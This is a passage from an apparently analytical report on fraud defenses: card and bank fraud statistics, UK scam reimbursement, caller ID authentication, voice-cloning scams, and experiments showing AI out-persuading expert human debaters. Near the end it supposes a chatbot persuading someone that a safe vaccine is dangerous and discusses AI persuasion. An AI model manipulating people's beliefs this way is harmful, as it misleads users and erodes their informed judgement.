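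The life-dinner principle carries over loosely, because a person who loses her savings may have more at stake than the scammer. The rare-enemy effect carries over better. Someone who expects to meet a skilled manipulator once in a lifetime has little reason to practice spotting one. Institutions can solve this problem by pooling experience. If 1 customer in 1,000 is targeted each year, most customers will never see the scam, but a bank with five million customers will see 5,000 cases a year.

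False alarms probably do more harm to people than to warblers, since a warbler gains nothing by accepting a foreign egg, while people learn a great deal from strangers. Suppose refusing an honest request costs $10 and refusing a dishonest one saves $500. Refusing every request then pays only if more than about 2% are dishonest. If AI raises the dishonest share from 1% to 5%, refusing them all becomes sensible, and honest strangers are turned away. But if a reliable check costs $1, checking every request pays once more than 0.2% are dishonest, and honest requests can still be accepted.

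## The record of payment card and bank fraud

Banks have been separating honest requests from dishonest ones for decades, and they record their losses. Whenever they found a cheap way to confirm that a payment came from the real customer, criminals turned to payments that the check didn't cover. Many criminals now persuade the customer to make the payment, which in Britain is called authorized push payment fraud. The record of bank fraud therefore shows how well defenses built against theft cope with persuasion.

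### Checking the card and the payment

A thief once needed little more than a card number to order goods by telephone. Banks and card networks responded with two checks. In an address check, the shop sends the numbers in the buyer's address to the bank that issued the card, which compares them with its records. This stops someone who copied a card number from a receipt but doesn't know where the cardholder lives. In a security code check, the shop asks for the short number printed on the card. That number isn't on the magnetic stripe, and shops may not keep it after the payment goes through, so a thief shouldn't find it on a copied stripe or in a stolen customer database. Neither check helps if the cardholder types all these details into a fake shop's website.

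From the early 1990s, banks also used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to detect fraud. The best known was Falcon, which the American company HNC Software introduced in 1992. These programs score each payment by how closely it resembles past fraud, based on the amount, the shop, the place and the customer's habits. If the score passes a cutoff, the bank blocks the payment or contacts the customer.

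A lower cutoff catches more fraud but also stops more genuine payments. As an invented example, suppose a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Each fraud it misses costs £150, and each genuine payment it stops costs £5 in staff time and lost business.

| Cutoff | Frauds stopped | Genuine payments stopped | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of false alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
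| High | 400 | 400 | £90,000 | £2,000 | £92,000 |
| Medium | 700 | 3,500 | £45,000 | £17,500 | £62,500 |
| Low | 900 | 30,000 | £15,000 | £150,000 | £165,000 |

The bank does best with the medium cutoff, although it lets 300 frauds through and stops five genuine payments for every fraud it catches. If the bank texts customers to ask whether a payment is genuine, cutting the cost of each false alarm to 50p, the low cutoff becomes the best choice, with a total cost of £30,000. The text message works because a customer has no reason to approve a stranger's purchase.

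Scoring also improves with use. Customers report payments they didn't make, so the frauds a program misses become training examples for the next version. If banks pool their examples, all of them can learn from a trick that has so far hit only one.

In Britain, detection has improved about as fast as attempts have grown. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banking trade body UK Finance, reports that banks prevented £986 million of card fraud in 2016 and £1,333 million in 2025, while losses fell from £618 million to £595 million. Attempted fraud, the sum of the two, rose by 20%, but the share that succeeded fell from 39% to 31%. The figures for prevented fraud are less certain than those for losses, because nobody knows exactly how much a blocked criminal would have taken.

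### How a chip defeats a copied card

A magnetic stripe gives the same data for every payment. A criminal who hides a reader in a cash machine can record that data and write it onto a blank card, and a machine that reads only stripes can't distinguish the copy from the original.

A payment card's chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. At each payment, the shop's terminal sends the chip the amount and a random number, and the chip uses its key to calculate a code from them. The bank can do the same calculation, so it can check the code.

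In a simplified version, the chip adds the amount to the random number, multiplies the sum by its key and reports the last two digits as the code. If the key is 37, the amount is £20 and the random number is 52, the chip calculates 37 × (20 + 52) = 2,664 and the code is 64. If the random number for the next £20 payment is 83, the chip calculates 37 × (20 + 83) = 3,811 and the code is 11. A thief who recorded the first payment has only the code 64, which is wrong for the second. Real chips use encryption that makes it impractical to work out the key from the codes.

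Chips worked well against counterfeit card fraud, which they were designed to stop. UK Finance credits them with a decline in this fraud that began in 2008. Losses from it fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, less than 1% of all card fraud. Criminals typically use the remaining counterfeit cards in countries that have not yet upgraded from magnetic stripes.

The technology was useful only if shops bought terminals that could read it, and at first they had little reason to. Suppose a terminal costs £300 and would prevent £100 of counterfeit fraud a year for five years. If the bank that issued the card bears the losses from fraud, the shop pays £300 and saves nothing. If the shop bears them, the terminal saves it £200 over the five years.

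The card networks therefore introduced a liability shift, in 2005 in Britain and in 2015 in the United States. When a criminal used a copy of a chip card at a shop that couldn't read chips, the shop's bank now bore the loss and usually passed it on to the shop. The rule made the business that could prevent the fraud pay for it.

### The move to online purchases

An online shop can't read a chip, so criminals there need only the details printed on the card. This makes online shopping an obvious place for fraud to move when chips block it elsewhere. UK Finance's figures show how each kind of fraud changed, including remote purchase fraud, which is the use of stolen card details online, by phone or by mail.

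| Year | Counterfeit cards | Remote purchase | All card fraud | Card fraud per £100 spent | Authorized push payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m | 8.4p | not comparable |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m | 7.0p | not comparable |
| 2020 | £8.7m | £452.6m | £574.2m | 7.6p | £420.7m |
| 2021 | £4.7m | £412.5m | £524.5m | 6.3p | £583.2m |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £551.3m | 5.8p | £459.7m |
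| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m | 5.7p | £576.4m |

Counterfeiting almost disappeared, but total card fraud fell by only 4% between 2016 and 2025, and remote purchases made up about 70% of it in both years. These totals don't prove that the same criminals switched methods, because online shopping was growing anyway and gave all fraudsters more opportunities.

Card fraud in Australia is concentrated in online purchases from overseas merchants, which account for 3% of spending on Australian cards but 52% of the fraud, according to the *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* from AusPayNet, the country's payments industry body. Fraud on these purchases came to $10.75 per $1,000 spent in the 2025 financial year, compared with a record low of 75 cents for online and other remote purchases within Australia.

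In response to online fraud, European law has required strong customer authentication since 2020, as A&O Shearman's *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025) notes. Customers have to prove who they are in two of three ways, using something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Often the bank sends a one-time passcode to the customer's phone, which a criminal who has stolen only the card details doesn't receive.

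The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that strong customer authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, especially on cards. It also warns that criminals increasingly manipulate the payer, which will require new defenses.

Britain kept the requirement after leaving the European Union. Its losses from remote purchase fraud fell from £452.6 million in 2020 to £360.5 million in 2023, then rose to £423.5 million in 2025. UK Finance says criminals are talking customers into revealing their passcodes, for instance to add a stolen card to a digital wallet on the criminal's own phone. The requirement was meant to work without relying on the customer's judgment, but it now depends on whether she believes the person asking for the code.

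Passcodes still limited the damage. The average loss per remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, so total losses hardly changed. A newer report, The Paypers' *UK Finance*, shows a 10% fall in remote purchase losses and a 19% fall in cases in the first half of 2026, after campaigns warned people not to share passcodes. The timing suggests the warnings helped, although there was no comparison group of customers who didn't see them.

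### Losses in money and losses per pound spent

UK Finance's ratio of card fraud losses to card spending fell by 32% between 2016 and 2025, from 0.084 to 0.057. UK Finance gives no unit, but these appear to be percentages, or 8.4p and 5.7p for every £100 spent. The losses themselves fell by 4%. The ratio fell more because card spending grew, and these figures imply growth of about 40%. The long-run change in the ratio is more reliable than the yearly changes. In 2018, for example, the ratio fell by 16% although losses rose by 19%.

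Worldwide card fraud has also declined relative to spending. The Nilson Report, a trade publication on payments, puts losses at $33.41 billion in 2024, almost the same as the $33.45 billion it gives for 2022 in *Card fraud losses worldwide in 2023*. Losses per $100 fell from 6.81 cents in 2022 to 6.58 cents in 2023 and 6.43 cents in 2024, according to *Global card fraud losses at 33 billion* (2026), a press release in the Mammoth Times. The United States accounted for 26% of card volume in 2024 but 42% of losses, or about 10 cents per $100, compared with about 5 cents elsewhere.

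Total payment fraud across the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, but the rate stayed at about 0.002% of the value of payments because payments grew at roughly the same pace as fraud. The risk to each euro sent was therefore about the same in both years.

The European rate is also low because it includes large transfers between companies, which lower the rate without making consumers any safer. If €4.2 billion is 0.002% of all payments, those payments total around €210 trillion, far more than households spend. An average can also hide differences between kinds of payment. Fraudulent card payments rose by only 4% to €1.3 billion, according to A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*, while fraudulent bank transfers made up more than half the total and grew much faster.

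The rate is the better measure of how well a defense protects each payment. Losses in money are closer to total harm (the product of attempts, reach, success and damage), but they also rise with prices. British losses to all payment fraud rose 6%, from £1,205 million in 2020 to £1,280 million in 2025, while consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter, so total losses fell after inflation. Losses to authorized push payment fraud rose by 37%, faster than prices.

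### When the victim makes the payment

Chips, passcodes and scoring help a bank decide whether a payment comes from its customer. In authorized push payment fraud, the payment does come from the customer, who has been tricked into sending it. She has the right phone and passcode, and if the bank asks whether she meant to send the money, she says yes. The text message that let the bank resolve false alarms easily is therefore of little use against this fraud.

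UK Finance divides these scams according to what the victim gets wrong. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay someone real, such as her lawyer, but a criminal gives her the wrong account number. This category also includes scams in which criminals pose as her bank, the police or her company's chief executive. In malicious payee fraud, she pays the person she intended to pay, but the goods, the investment or the romance is fake.

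Losses to malicious redirection fell from £220 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025, while losses to malicious payee fraud rose from £201 million to £437 million.

One likely reason is Confirmation of Payee, a service that compares the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account. A customer who thinks she is paying her lawyer gets a warning before the money leaves if the account belongs to a stranger. The service now covers over 99% of UK payments, according to FF News. It works because the scam depends on a false belief about who owns an account, which the bank can check. In a romance scam, the false belief is about whether the other person is sincere, which the bank has no way to verify. UK Finance says that people who trust the payee are likely to go ahead regardless of warnings.

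These scams are also harder to score. Romance scams involved an average of 9.7 payments per case in 2025, and the first payments were usually small. By the time the amounts become unusual, the customer has a history of paying that person, so the payments look more like her normal behavior.

The fall in one kind of impersonation scam suggests that warnings can work against persuasion. Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and cases fell by 80%. UK Finance thinks that advertising campaigns and warnings during payment probably caused this, but part of the fall may be due to criminals moving to other scams.

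The warning against this scam is unusually easy to follow. No real bank asks customers to move their savings to a "safe account", so someone who refuses every such request never turns down an honest one. Customers do well when real and fake requests differ in some obvious way like this. A rule against all investment offers would make people miss good investments, and a rule against paying online sellers would stop them shopping online.

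### Making banks pay

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers who fall for these scams. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. They can deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were careless, but they can do neither if a customer's vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

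Charging the receiving firm was the bigger change. Many large banks already refunded their own customers under a voluntary code, but firms that held the scammers' accounts generally paid nothing. These firms could have prevented losses that fell on someone else, as with the card terminals.

The regulator hired the consultancy Frontier Economics to assess the policy. Its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the value of scams sent through Faster Payments, the main system for bank transfers, was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower in the policy's first year than in 2023. Because transfers were growing, losses per £1 million sent fell more steeply, from £181 to £116.

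The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no control group, and Frontier relied partly on comparing how much different firms improved. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud before the policy cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. This is what one would expect if liability pushed the worst performers to act. But unusually bad figures tend to improve in the next period anyway, and some of the worst performers were adopting controls that other firms already had.

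Interviews make the effect of liability more believable. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its potential losses led the chief executive to review its fraud controls. It then added scoring models, closer monitoring of incoming money and a way to hold risky payments. It reported losses about 50% lower than it had forecast.

UK Finance shows authorized push payment losses rising by 19% in 2025, which appears to contradict Frontier. The main difference is that Frontier counts scams by when they happened, and UK Finance by when the bank closed the case. To compare periods fairly, Frontier also had to leave out scams that took more than six months to report. Victims can take 18 months on average to report investment scams, so many of the cases in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably began before the rule.

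That explanation works less well for the newest figures. Authorized push payment losses rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m*. Excluding investment scams, the increase was about 18%. Losses to purchase scams rose by 24%, and buyers usually notice within weeks when goods don't arrive. UK Finance's figures include payments that the rule doesn't cover, so they don't refute Frontier's estimate for the first year, but they give reason to doubt that the improvement lasted.

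Some of the fraud probably moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Frontier estimates that consumers' losses on international transfers, which the rule excludes, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused the whole increase, displacement offset slightly more than half of the £73 million gain. The consumer group Which? also points to the growth of scams between accounts at the same bank, which are also excluded from mandatory reimbursement.

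Whether the policy was worthwhile depends heavily on displacement. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and paperwork, and before accounting for displacement, the quantified benefits exceeded these costs by £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then adds £18 million for scams that victims have yet to report and subtracts the £39 million for displacement, which leaves a result between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. It considers a gain more likely, because fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

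Victims now recover more of their money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the rule's first 18 months, firms returned 88% of losses within its scope, or £316 million. Frontier puts the increase at 54% to 65% when it includes scams outside that scope.

A common objection to reimbursement is that people who expect a refund will take less care. There is little sign of this so far, as firms rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness. But only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy, so most could not have become less careful because of it. The risk could grow as more people learn of it.

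When banks refund the victim of a transfer scam, they reduce her loss, but the scam stays just as profitable because the refund comes from the banks. Bank transfers are hard to recover because they arrive almost at once and the scammer quickly moves the money on through other accounts. By contrast, when a cardholder disputes a purchase, the card network can often recover the payment from the shop's bank.

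A delay can stop the payment. UK Finance describes two customers who had paid roofers £16,000 and went back to their bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A staff member became suspicious and called the police, who arrested two men waiting outside in a van. The scheme that trains staff to do this prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025, or nearly £5,000 per emergency call. The customers may have been completely convinced, but the staff member had never spoken to the roofers and could judge the payment for herself.

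### What carries over to persuasion

Many scams that use AI will still end in a bank transfer, which banks can check like any other. For example, a bank can recognize a receiving account that other customers have reported, however convincing the scam was.

So far, banks have borne much more of the liability than the companies through which scammers find their victims. UK Finance says 66% of authorized push payment cases in 2025 began online, accounting for 32% of losses, and another 17% began through telecommunications. It wants technology and telecoms companies to help pay for prevention. Banks would benefit from sharing the cost, but the argument fits what happened with chip terminals and receiving banks. A social media company can remove a fake advertisement before anyone believes it. In one trial, a major platform detected 30% more fraudulent advertisements when it used intelligence shared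 by banks.

Manipulation that changes a belief is harder to handle this way. If a chatbot persuades someone that a safe vaccine is dangerous, there is no payment to score. The chatbot's operator could score the conversation instead, but it would have trouble learning which conversations were harmful, because people who have acquired a false belief see nothing to complain about, unlike cardholders who find strange charges. False alarms are also more serious. A bank that stops a genuine payment can release it an hour later, but a filter that suppresses an honest argument may leave people permanently worse informed.

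Liability requires a measurable loss. A regulator can order two banks to split £10,000, but it would struggle to say what a manipulated vote was worth or how much the chatbot influenced the voter's decision. People can sometimes stop or undo an action they were manipulated into. A buyer can cancel many online purchases within a set period, and a patient can change her mind before surgery. But a voter can't withdraw a secret ballot, even if she discovers the next day that someone deceived her.

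## The record of telephone scams and caller ID authentication

A payment card's chip lets a bank check that the card is genuine. Telephone companies have built a similar check for the number shown on an incoming call. Large American carriers have had to use it since 2021, so there are about five years of evidence on how scammers responded.

### Why caller ID was easy to fake

Caller ID displays whatever number the caller's side of the network sends. This worked well enough when a few large companies ran the telephone system and could trust one another. Internet calling, or VoIP, opened the network to thousands of smaller companies and to customers whose own software sets the number. Scammers can therefore display a bank's number, or one that looks local to the person they are calling, a practice known as spoofing.

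Carriers can't block every call that displays a number other than the one it came from, because some of these calls are legitimate. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal from the US telecommunications regulator, gives the example of a business that displays its main number on all outgoing calls.

VoIP also made robocalling, or sending a recorded message to huge numbers of people, cheap. Suppose a call costs half a cent, and 1 call in 20,000 leads someone to lose $500. A million calls then cost $5,000 and bring in $25,000. At five cents a call, the same campaign would lose $25,000.

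### How a carrier signs a call

The American system for checking numbers is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of technical standards behind it. It works in four steps:

1. The caller's carrier decides how much it knows about the caller and the number, and picks one of three levels, A, B or C.
2. It puts the level, both telephone numbers and the time into a short record, signs the record with a secret key, and sends it along with the call.
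3. The carrier of the person being called looks up the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. If anyone has altered the number on the way, the check fails.
4. That carrier uses the result, along with other information such as calling patterns, to decide whether to connect the call, label it as a likely scam or block it.

A scammer can't reuse a signature from one call on another, because each signature covers the time and the number called. For the same reason, thieves can't reuse the codes from a payment chip.

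The levels reflect what the signing carrier knows:

- **A (full):** it knows the customer and has verified that the customer may use the number.
- **B (partial):** it knows the customer but hasn't verified the number.
- **C (gateway):** it has no relationship with the caller, as when it passes on a call from abroad.

Even a correct A-level attestation is not evidence that the caller is honest. A scammer who rents a phone number in his own company's name has the right to use it, so his carrier should give his calls an A. The signature makes it harder for him to display a bank's number and helps investigators find the carrier that let his calls onto the network, but it doesn't stop him from saying he is calling from the bank.

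### Missing signatures and undeserved ones

In the TRACED Act of 2019, Congress ordered carriers to adopt caller ID authentication. The law required "speedy implementation", according to the *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2026). The FCC set a deadline of June 30, 2021 for large carriers and gave many smaller ones more time.

Many calls still arrive without a signature. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that use internet technology, so a call that crosses older equipment loses its signature. TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, measures the share of calls its customers receive that arrive signed. That share fell from a peak of 49.3% in October 2024 to 40.4% in June 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* (2025), and to 38.0% by September, according to *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025). *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August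 2026* (2026) shows a recovery to a record 54.8%.

Most of the gap in caller ID authentication is among smaller carriers. In 2025, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, which summarizes a report by the telecom company TNS. That year, the FCC proposed requiring carriers with older networks to adopt another way of checking caller ID (PolicyRisk, *FCC considers caller-ID authentication rules for companies on older networks*, 2025).

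Other calls carry a signature they shouldn't have. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. The FCC reports that more than half of them had an A-level or B-level attestation. It also cites an industry estimate that 48% of illegal calls have an A-level attestation.

An A still carries some information despite these figures. The table applies TransNexus's rates for August 2026 to 10,000 calls. The last row is the total minus the other rows, and it includes some signed calls for which TransNexus gives no level.

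| Signature | Calls | Robocalls among them | Share that are robocalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,380 | 54 | 1.6% |
| B | 570 | 22 | 3.8% |
| C | 800 | 62 | 7.8% |
| None, or level not given | 5,250 | 182 | 3.5% |
| All calls | 10,000 | 320 | 3.2% |

A call with an A-level attestation is half as likely as the average call to be a robocall. Many robocalls have an A mainly because it is by far the most common level. But an A is much too weak to filter calls by itself. A phone that rejected every call without one would block 266 of the 320 robocalls but also 6,354 other calls, about 24 for each robocall.

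Carriers give out undeserved signatures partly because they earn money from the calls. One company told the FCC that carriers are paid for the volume of their traffic, not its integrity. Other companies' customers bear the harm, as banks bore the cost of counterfeit cards before the liability shift.

Scammers can also get signatures without any mistake by the carrier. The FCC (2025) found that they were getting around its caller ID rules through VoIP companies with direct access to telephone numbers. TNS describes another method, SIM box fraud. A SIM box holds many mobile SIM cards and turns internet calls into ordinary mobile calls from real numbers, so scammers don't need to spoof a number.

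Removing the worst carriers should be feasible because there are few of them. In an analysis by the company ZipDX, 45 carriers accounted for 90% of problematic calls, while the FCC's robocall database lists 10,872 companies. But removal has been slow. TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026) reports that the FCC warned one carrier about suspected illegal calls in September 2025 and removed it only in March 2026. Meanwhile, the carrier kept transmitting calls that impersonated banks and internet providers.

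STI-GA, the industry body that controls who may sign calls, could act faster. In its *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026), it argues that industry control lets it react quickly, and says it added and removed many carriers in 2025 after government orders. But it told the FCC that it had never permanently removed a carrier on its own initiative, except for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. The FCC now proposes stricter vetting and asks whether ten business days would be long enough to review evidence against a carrier.

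### Calls, complaints and losses

The number of robocalls has barely changed since signing began. The call-blocking company YouMail estimates that Americans received between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. Its estimates were 52.8 billion for 2024 and 52.5 billion for 2025. The total fell to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, but ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports that monthly calls had risen by more than 15% since October. About half of July's robocalls were telemarketing or suspected scams, and the rest included wanted calls, such as appointment reminders.

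Complaint data are more encouraging. Americans complained about unwanted calls 5.0 million times in the 2021 fiscal year and 2.1 million times in 2024, according to the *DNC Data Book 2025* from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. Complaints then rose to 2.6 million in 2025. The FTC takes this as a sign that unwanted calls are about 48% lower than in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with YouMail's flat totals. Scam calls may have fallen while other robocalls rose, but people may also have stopped complaining or stopped answering.

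Reported fraud losses have grown, mostly through channels other than phone calls. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, nearly 430% more than in 2020, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FTC attributes the increase largely to more people losing $100,000 or more. Because few victims report, it estimates that actual losses in 2024 may have been as high as $195.9 billion.

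| How the scammer made contact | Reported losses, 2025 | Share of reports with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | $2.1 billion | 28% |
| Website or app | $1.1 billion | 31% |
| Phone call | $1.1 billion | 11% |
| Text message | $639 million | 7% |
| Email | $569 million | 10% |

The losses come from Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026), and the shares come from the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). The losses add up to only about a third of the $15.9 billion, partly because many reports don't identify a contact method.

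Losses that began on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020. Losses by phone haven't fallen, so the increase probably isn't due to scammers leaving the phone because of STIR/SHAKEN. Calls, texts and emails together accounted for about $1.9 billion of losses in 2024, according to Military Consumer, and about $2.3 billion in 2025. Scammers also have other reasons to use social media, such as cheap advertisements that they can aim at people by age and interests.

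The median loss in 2024 was $1,500 when people dealt with scammers by phone. For people aged 80 and over, phone calls caused more losses in 2025 than any other contact method. Texts were the most common contact method in fraud reports overall but made up only 7% of reports with a loss, so counting attempts instead of money would make texting look like the main problem.

It is therefore hard to say how much STIR/SHAKEN has helped, because no similar country went without it while everything else stayed the same, and robocalls might have kept growing if spoofing had remained easy. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) concludes that FCC measures have reduced some kinds of spoofing but haven't stopped scam calls, especially those from abroad or through resold numbers. That fits the design of STIR/SHAKEN, which checks phone numbers. The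 FCC's first official review, in 2022, judged the system only on whether it could authenticate caller ID, as Mondaq's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025) notes, so the system could pass even if losses kept rising.

### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Britain has concentrated on calls from abroad. Since 2023, its regulator, Ofcom, has expected phone companies to block calls that arrive from overseas but display a British landline number. This doesn't require signatures, because the company that receives the call at the border can see where it came from. Mobile numbers were harder, because an overseas call that displays a British mobile number may come from a British customer on holiday.

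Losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff were already falling when the blocking began, and it may have caused part of the fall that UK Finance attributes to warnings. Scammers posing as a bank had relied on displaying a plausible British number.

Singapore's main measure is a registry of the names under which organizations send text messages. Registration has been mandatory since January 2023, and phones show messages from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". A scammer can't register a bank's name, so his messages no longer appear alongside the bank's real ones. Even so, Singapore's total scam losses were about S$660 million in 2022, S$650 million in 2023 and S$1.1 billion in 2024, according to police. Those totals include scams on messaging apps, which the registry doesn't cover, so it may have worked well on texts while doing little to reduce total losses.

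Australia has the most encouraging loss figures. Its National Anti-Scam Centre, which opened in July 2023, combines reports from banks, phone companies, police and the public, so that one organization can block a phone number or website reported to another. Reported losses fell from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Reported losses in the United States rose by at least a third over the same two years.

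The Centre can't take credit for the whole fall. It was open for only half of 2023, phone companies were already blocking scam calls under an earlier industry code, and banks were tightening their own checks. But coordination is a plausible reason for part of the difference, because many scams start on one company's service and end on another's. The United States still had no government-wide strategy against scams in March 2026, when *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, the GAO, urged the government to produce one quickly.

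### Cloned voices

AI voice cloning lets a caller imitate a specific person using a recording of their speech. The best-documented American case combined a cloned voice with a spoofed number. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote. The calls displayed the number of a former state party official who had nothing to do with them. According to the FCC, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave 3,978 of the calls an A-level attestation.

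The signatures should have helped here, because the caller had no right to use the number, but they failed because Lingo vouched for the number without properly checking that right. If Lingo had given the calls a C rating, voters' carriers would have had more reason to be suspicious, however good the imitation was.

In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under a 1991 law, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one in a robocall. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

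The ruling makes it easier to punish callers whom investigators can identify and reach, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign criminal who is already committing fraud. The FTC acknowledges that civil penalties won't always dissuade people willing to commit crimes, and that cases abroad are difficult and expensive. It has therefore also targeted the companies that give these criminals access to the phone network, sending warning letters to more than 30 VoIP providers.

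A clone that can hold a conversation is more dangerous than a recording. In a fraud that became public in 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Caller ID authentication would not have prevented this, but calling one of those colleagues on a known number probably would have.

It is much less clear how common cloned voices are in phone scams. FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis* describes a congressional report that says scam callers increasingly use them, but gives no count. In the TNS survey, 77% of Americans said they were worried about AI impersonation, but that is a measure of concern, not fraud. Victims' reports aren't a reliable guide either, because a grandfather who thought he heard his grandson crying on the phone may have been too upset to tell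 a cloned voice from an actor's.

Caller ID authentication doesn't depend on how the caller sounds, which is an advantage as imitated voices improve. A scammer may imitate someone's daughter perfectly, but if he can't display her number, he has to explain why she is calling from a strange phone. But "I lost my phone" is an easy explanation, and a frightened parent may accept it.

### Letting the phone ring

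Many people have adapted by not answering calls from unknown numbers. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of American adults said they generally answered such calls on their cellphones. Another 67% said they didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% said they ignored the voicemail too.

This cuts the share of people reached, whether the caller is a human or an AI, and requires no skill at detecting lies. But calls are so cheap that scammers can make up for much of the loss by making more of them. If the share of people who answer falls from 50% to 20%, a scammer needs two and a half times as many calls to reach the same number of people. In the earlier example, that would raise the campaign's cost from $5,000 to $12,500, which is still half of what it brings in.

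The people who keep answering the phone may be the ones scammers most want to reach. Some are lonely or unusually trusting, and others are waiting for a call from a hospital. Scammers can also reach people through voicemail, by leaving a message in a cloned voice that asks a relative to call back.

Much of the harm falls on honest callers. A doctor's office may have to call several times with a test result, and a bank may fail to reach a customer whose account is being emptied. Pollsters have had trouble for longer. Response rates to Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, partly because of robocalls. The FCC (2025) links robocalls to declining confidence in the whole telephone network.

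The FCC hopes to restore some of that confidence by having phones display a verified name for the caller. Under its proposal, a carrier could show customers that a call has an A-level attestation only if it also showed who was calling. This would help people recognize calls they want, such as one from a hospital. But it could backfire if carriers keep giving out undeserved signatures, because a false name marked as verified is more convincing than an unknown number.

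Opting out of unwanted calls and texts can stop useful ones too. Under a rule the FCC had planned, a customer who opted out of a company's payment reminders could also have stopped receiving its fraud alerts. National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) reports that the FCC abandoned that approach on September 30, 2026. From November 25, a company may treat such an opt-out as covering only the kind of message the customer objected to, so a bank can still send fraud alerts to someone who has declined its payment reminders.

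## Experiments on how persuasive AI has become

Filters and caller ID checks reduce the number of people a manipulator reaches. Once someone reads a message, the harm depends on how persuasive the message is. Researchers have measured persuasiveness in controlled experiments, most of which test persuasion in general rather than manipulation.

### AI against expert human persuaders

The most thorough comparison so far, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments, whose methods the researchers committed to in advance. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted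 with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers sought out strong human competitors. They ran a tournament among 1,154 laypeople and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose which issues to argue.

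| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Shift in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; a week's notice | 6.9 pp |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour; same prizes; about £8 per conversation | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation; 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 pp |
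| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | As above, but about £10 per conversation; 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI | 6 models | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13.9 pp |

The AI figure is an average for the first two experiments. In an analysis that includes the third, AI's lead over the elite debaters is 4.6 points instead of 5.6. No individual human matched the AI average, and the best scored an estimated 9.9 points.

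AI's lead was fairly consistent across listeners. In 49 overlapping groups defined by demographics, politics and psychology, the lead ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points and was statistically significant in 45. It was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

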